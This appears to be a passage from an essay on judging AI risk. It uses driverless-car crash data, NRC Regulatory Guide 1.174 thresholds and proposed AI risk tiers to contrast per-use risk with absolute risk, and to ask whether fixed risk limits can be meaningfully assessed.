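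Driverless crashes look milder partly because many of the cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares human and driverless crashes that involved an injury, a tow or a deployed airbag. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but about half of the driverless cars had no passengers. When they did have passengers, somebody was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This correction is approximate because driverless cars with passengers may travel on different roads or at different times from empty ones.

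The two sides also report crashes differently. IIHS says that people fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies had to report even minor scrapes until the rules changed in 2025. Its researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported, which were 22% of the 736 they considered. Different judgments would have changed the 68% figure, but only very different ones would have eliminated the gap.

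The evidence is weaker for deaths. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a reprint of a company blog post, explains that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison. It also reports that human drivers on surface streets were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often in Memphis as in Boston, so a national average would be a poor baseline for either city. The crash record also can't reveal a failure that hasn't happened yet, such as a faulty software update that affects every car at once. "Safer than a human driver" therefore gives a usable level of risk for ordinary crashes but not for rare disasters, where driverless cars have the same problem as other AI systems.

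### Safer per use, more harm in total

A design that is safer per use can do more harm in total if people use it more. Waymo acknowledges that more miles bring more collisions, so it recommends comparing rates. Its figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, a driverless fleet would have as many injury crashes as human drivers if it drove 5.6 times as far. Driving is unlikely to increase that much, but some of the extra trips will replace journeys by train or on foot.

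Waymo's total also includes miles driven without passengers, which TechSpot reports were nearly half of its miles. If the share was 48%, the IIHS rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles becomes about 2.5 per million miles *with a passenger*, which is 39% below the human rate instead of 68%. This calculation is unfair to Waymo in a comparison with ordinary taxis, which also drive empty between fares, but fairer in a comparison with people driving themselves.

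The use of AI models can grow much faster than road traffic, because companies can run as many copies as their computers allow. Suppose each use of model A has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and each use of model B has half that chance. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

| Number of uses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9.5% | 4.9% |
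| 1 billion | 63% | 39% |
| 10 billion | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Model B is safer in every row. But if people used A 100 million times and would use B a billion times, switching to B would raise the chance of a catastrophe from 9.5% to 39%. With 10 billion uses, the choice between the models hardly matters, and only a much lower risk per use would help. These figures are only illustrative because they assume that uses are independent, but the same hidden fault could affect every use of a model.

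Someone who compares two designs by their risk per use therefore has to predict how much people will use each. People will often use the safer design more, partly because it is safer.

### The nuclear regulator's two tests

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers both the added risk and the plant's existing risk when the owner of a nuclear plant asks to change its design or operation. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets rules for the frequency of damage to the reactor's core and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material.

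| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| None, or a clear decrease | The change passes the test for core damage |
| Less than 1 in a million | NRC considers it even if nobody has calculated the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | NRC considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | NRC would not normally consider it |

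The limits for a large release are ten times stricter, and a change should meet both sets. The change must also preserve safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

Suppose two plants each want to make a change that would add 4 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC would consider the request if the plant's total yearly chance were 50 in a million, but not if it were 200 in a million. A rule based only on the added risk would treat the two plants alike.

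NRC asks for less evidence about a plant's total risk if a change reduces risk or increases it very slightly, so the owner can use a less thorough risk analysis. But even for a very small increase, if other evidence suggests that the plant's total risk is well above 1 in 10,000, the owner should look for ways to reduce the risk instead of adding to it. NRC also expects the analysis to include the effects of earlier changes, which makes baseline drift easier to notice.

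An AI regulator could copy the structure of this rule without its numbers. It could allow a new model that adds almost no risk, unless there were signs that the total was already too high, and require evidence about the total before allowing a model that adds more. But to judge that a model adds almost no risk, the regulator would need an absolute estimate of the increase. Nuclear engineers can roughly calculate an increase of 1 in a million because they can model how a changed valve or pump affects the rest of the plant. AI developers can't yet do this for a change in training.

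### Fixed risk tiers for AI

Some researchers want to classify AI systems by absolute risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a summary of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, proposes setting tiers of expected harm in advance and specifying the safeguards each tier requires. The tiers might run from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". Under this proposal, a company should not deploy a system if no safeguard can reduce its risk to an acceptable level.

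Caputo and colleagues prefer tiers based on numbers, in the form "an X% chance of Y harm". They consider cyberattacks a good place to start because organizations already record many attacks, and minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones. Where the error bars are too large, they would use scenarios instead, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower tiers. If that is also impossible, they would base the tiers on what a system can do.

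Tiers without numbers can put risks in the wrong order. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, gives the example of two biological agents, each scored from 1 to 6 on three properties. Scores of 3 and 4 count as "medium", and 5 and 6 as "high". Agent A scores 3, 3 and 6, or medium, medium and high. Agent B scores 4, 4 and 4, or medium on everything, so A looks worse. But if the risk depends on the product of the scores, A's is 54 and B's is 64, which makes B worse. (Rozell's article gives A's product as 36, a slip that doesn't affect the point.)

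Broad labels can also hide very large differences. If the top tier is "more than 1,000 deaths", a system that could kill 2,000 people belongs in the same tier as one that could kill a billion. Rozell recommends combining a simple numerical model with expert judgment, or using just one of the two when time is very short. But for AI catastrophes, the experts would also have to supply most of the model's numbers.

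### Is a fixed limit only apparent rigor?

A legal limit on a risk that nobody can measure may be worse than no limit. Suppose a law bans any model with more than a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. A company could hire someone like the earlier optimist, who put design A's risk at 0.1%, instead of the pessimist, who put it at 10%. It could then truthfully say that its assessor had found the model well within the limit. The public would see a precise rule and a passing result, although the result depended mainly on who did the assessment. If the company claimed only that its model was safer than the last one, it could at least test that claim.

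Caputo and colleagues partly answer this by adding a safety buffer to each tier, which should be wider when measurements are less certain and when the potential harm is greater. If estimates can be ten times too low, a model would need an estimate below 0.1% to meet a limit of 1%. The buffer makes overconfidence less dangerous, but someone has to know how wrong the estimates can be. If they could be 10,000 times too low, the model would need an estimate below 1 in a million, and the limit would almost be a ban. That may be the right policy, but a government that wants a ban should argue for it openly.

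Assessors can use a fixed limit without claiming to measure risk exactly, as the NRC does. It calls its numbers "indicative" and the lines between its categories "intentionally blurry", because the calculations are too approximate to settle a case by themselves. Assessors can still use the limit to identify requests that are clearly unacceptable and those close enough to a boundary to need a closer review.

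A company that refuses to name a risk limit still makes an assumption about absolute risk when it releases a model. Suppose it expects $1 billion in benefits from the release, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. If the company releases the model after weighing the two, it is assuming that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. If it has to state that assumption, other people can challenge it.

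The objection still holds for very strict limits. No developer can now show that a frontier model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and certifying this would give false assurance. Assessors may be able to check a looser limit. In the earlier example with anchors, model B's risk was between about 1 in 1.1 million and 1 in 9,400. Assessors who trusted that range could not tell whether B met a limit of 1 in 100,000, but they could be fairly confident that it met a limit of 1 in 1,000.
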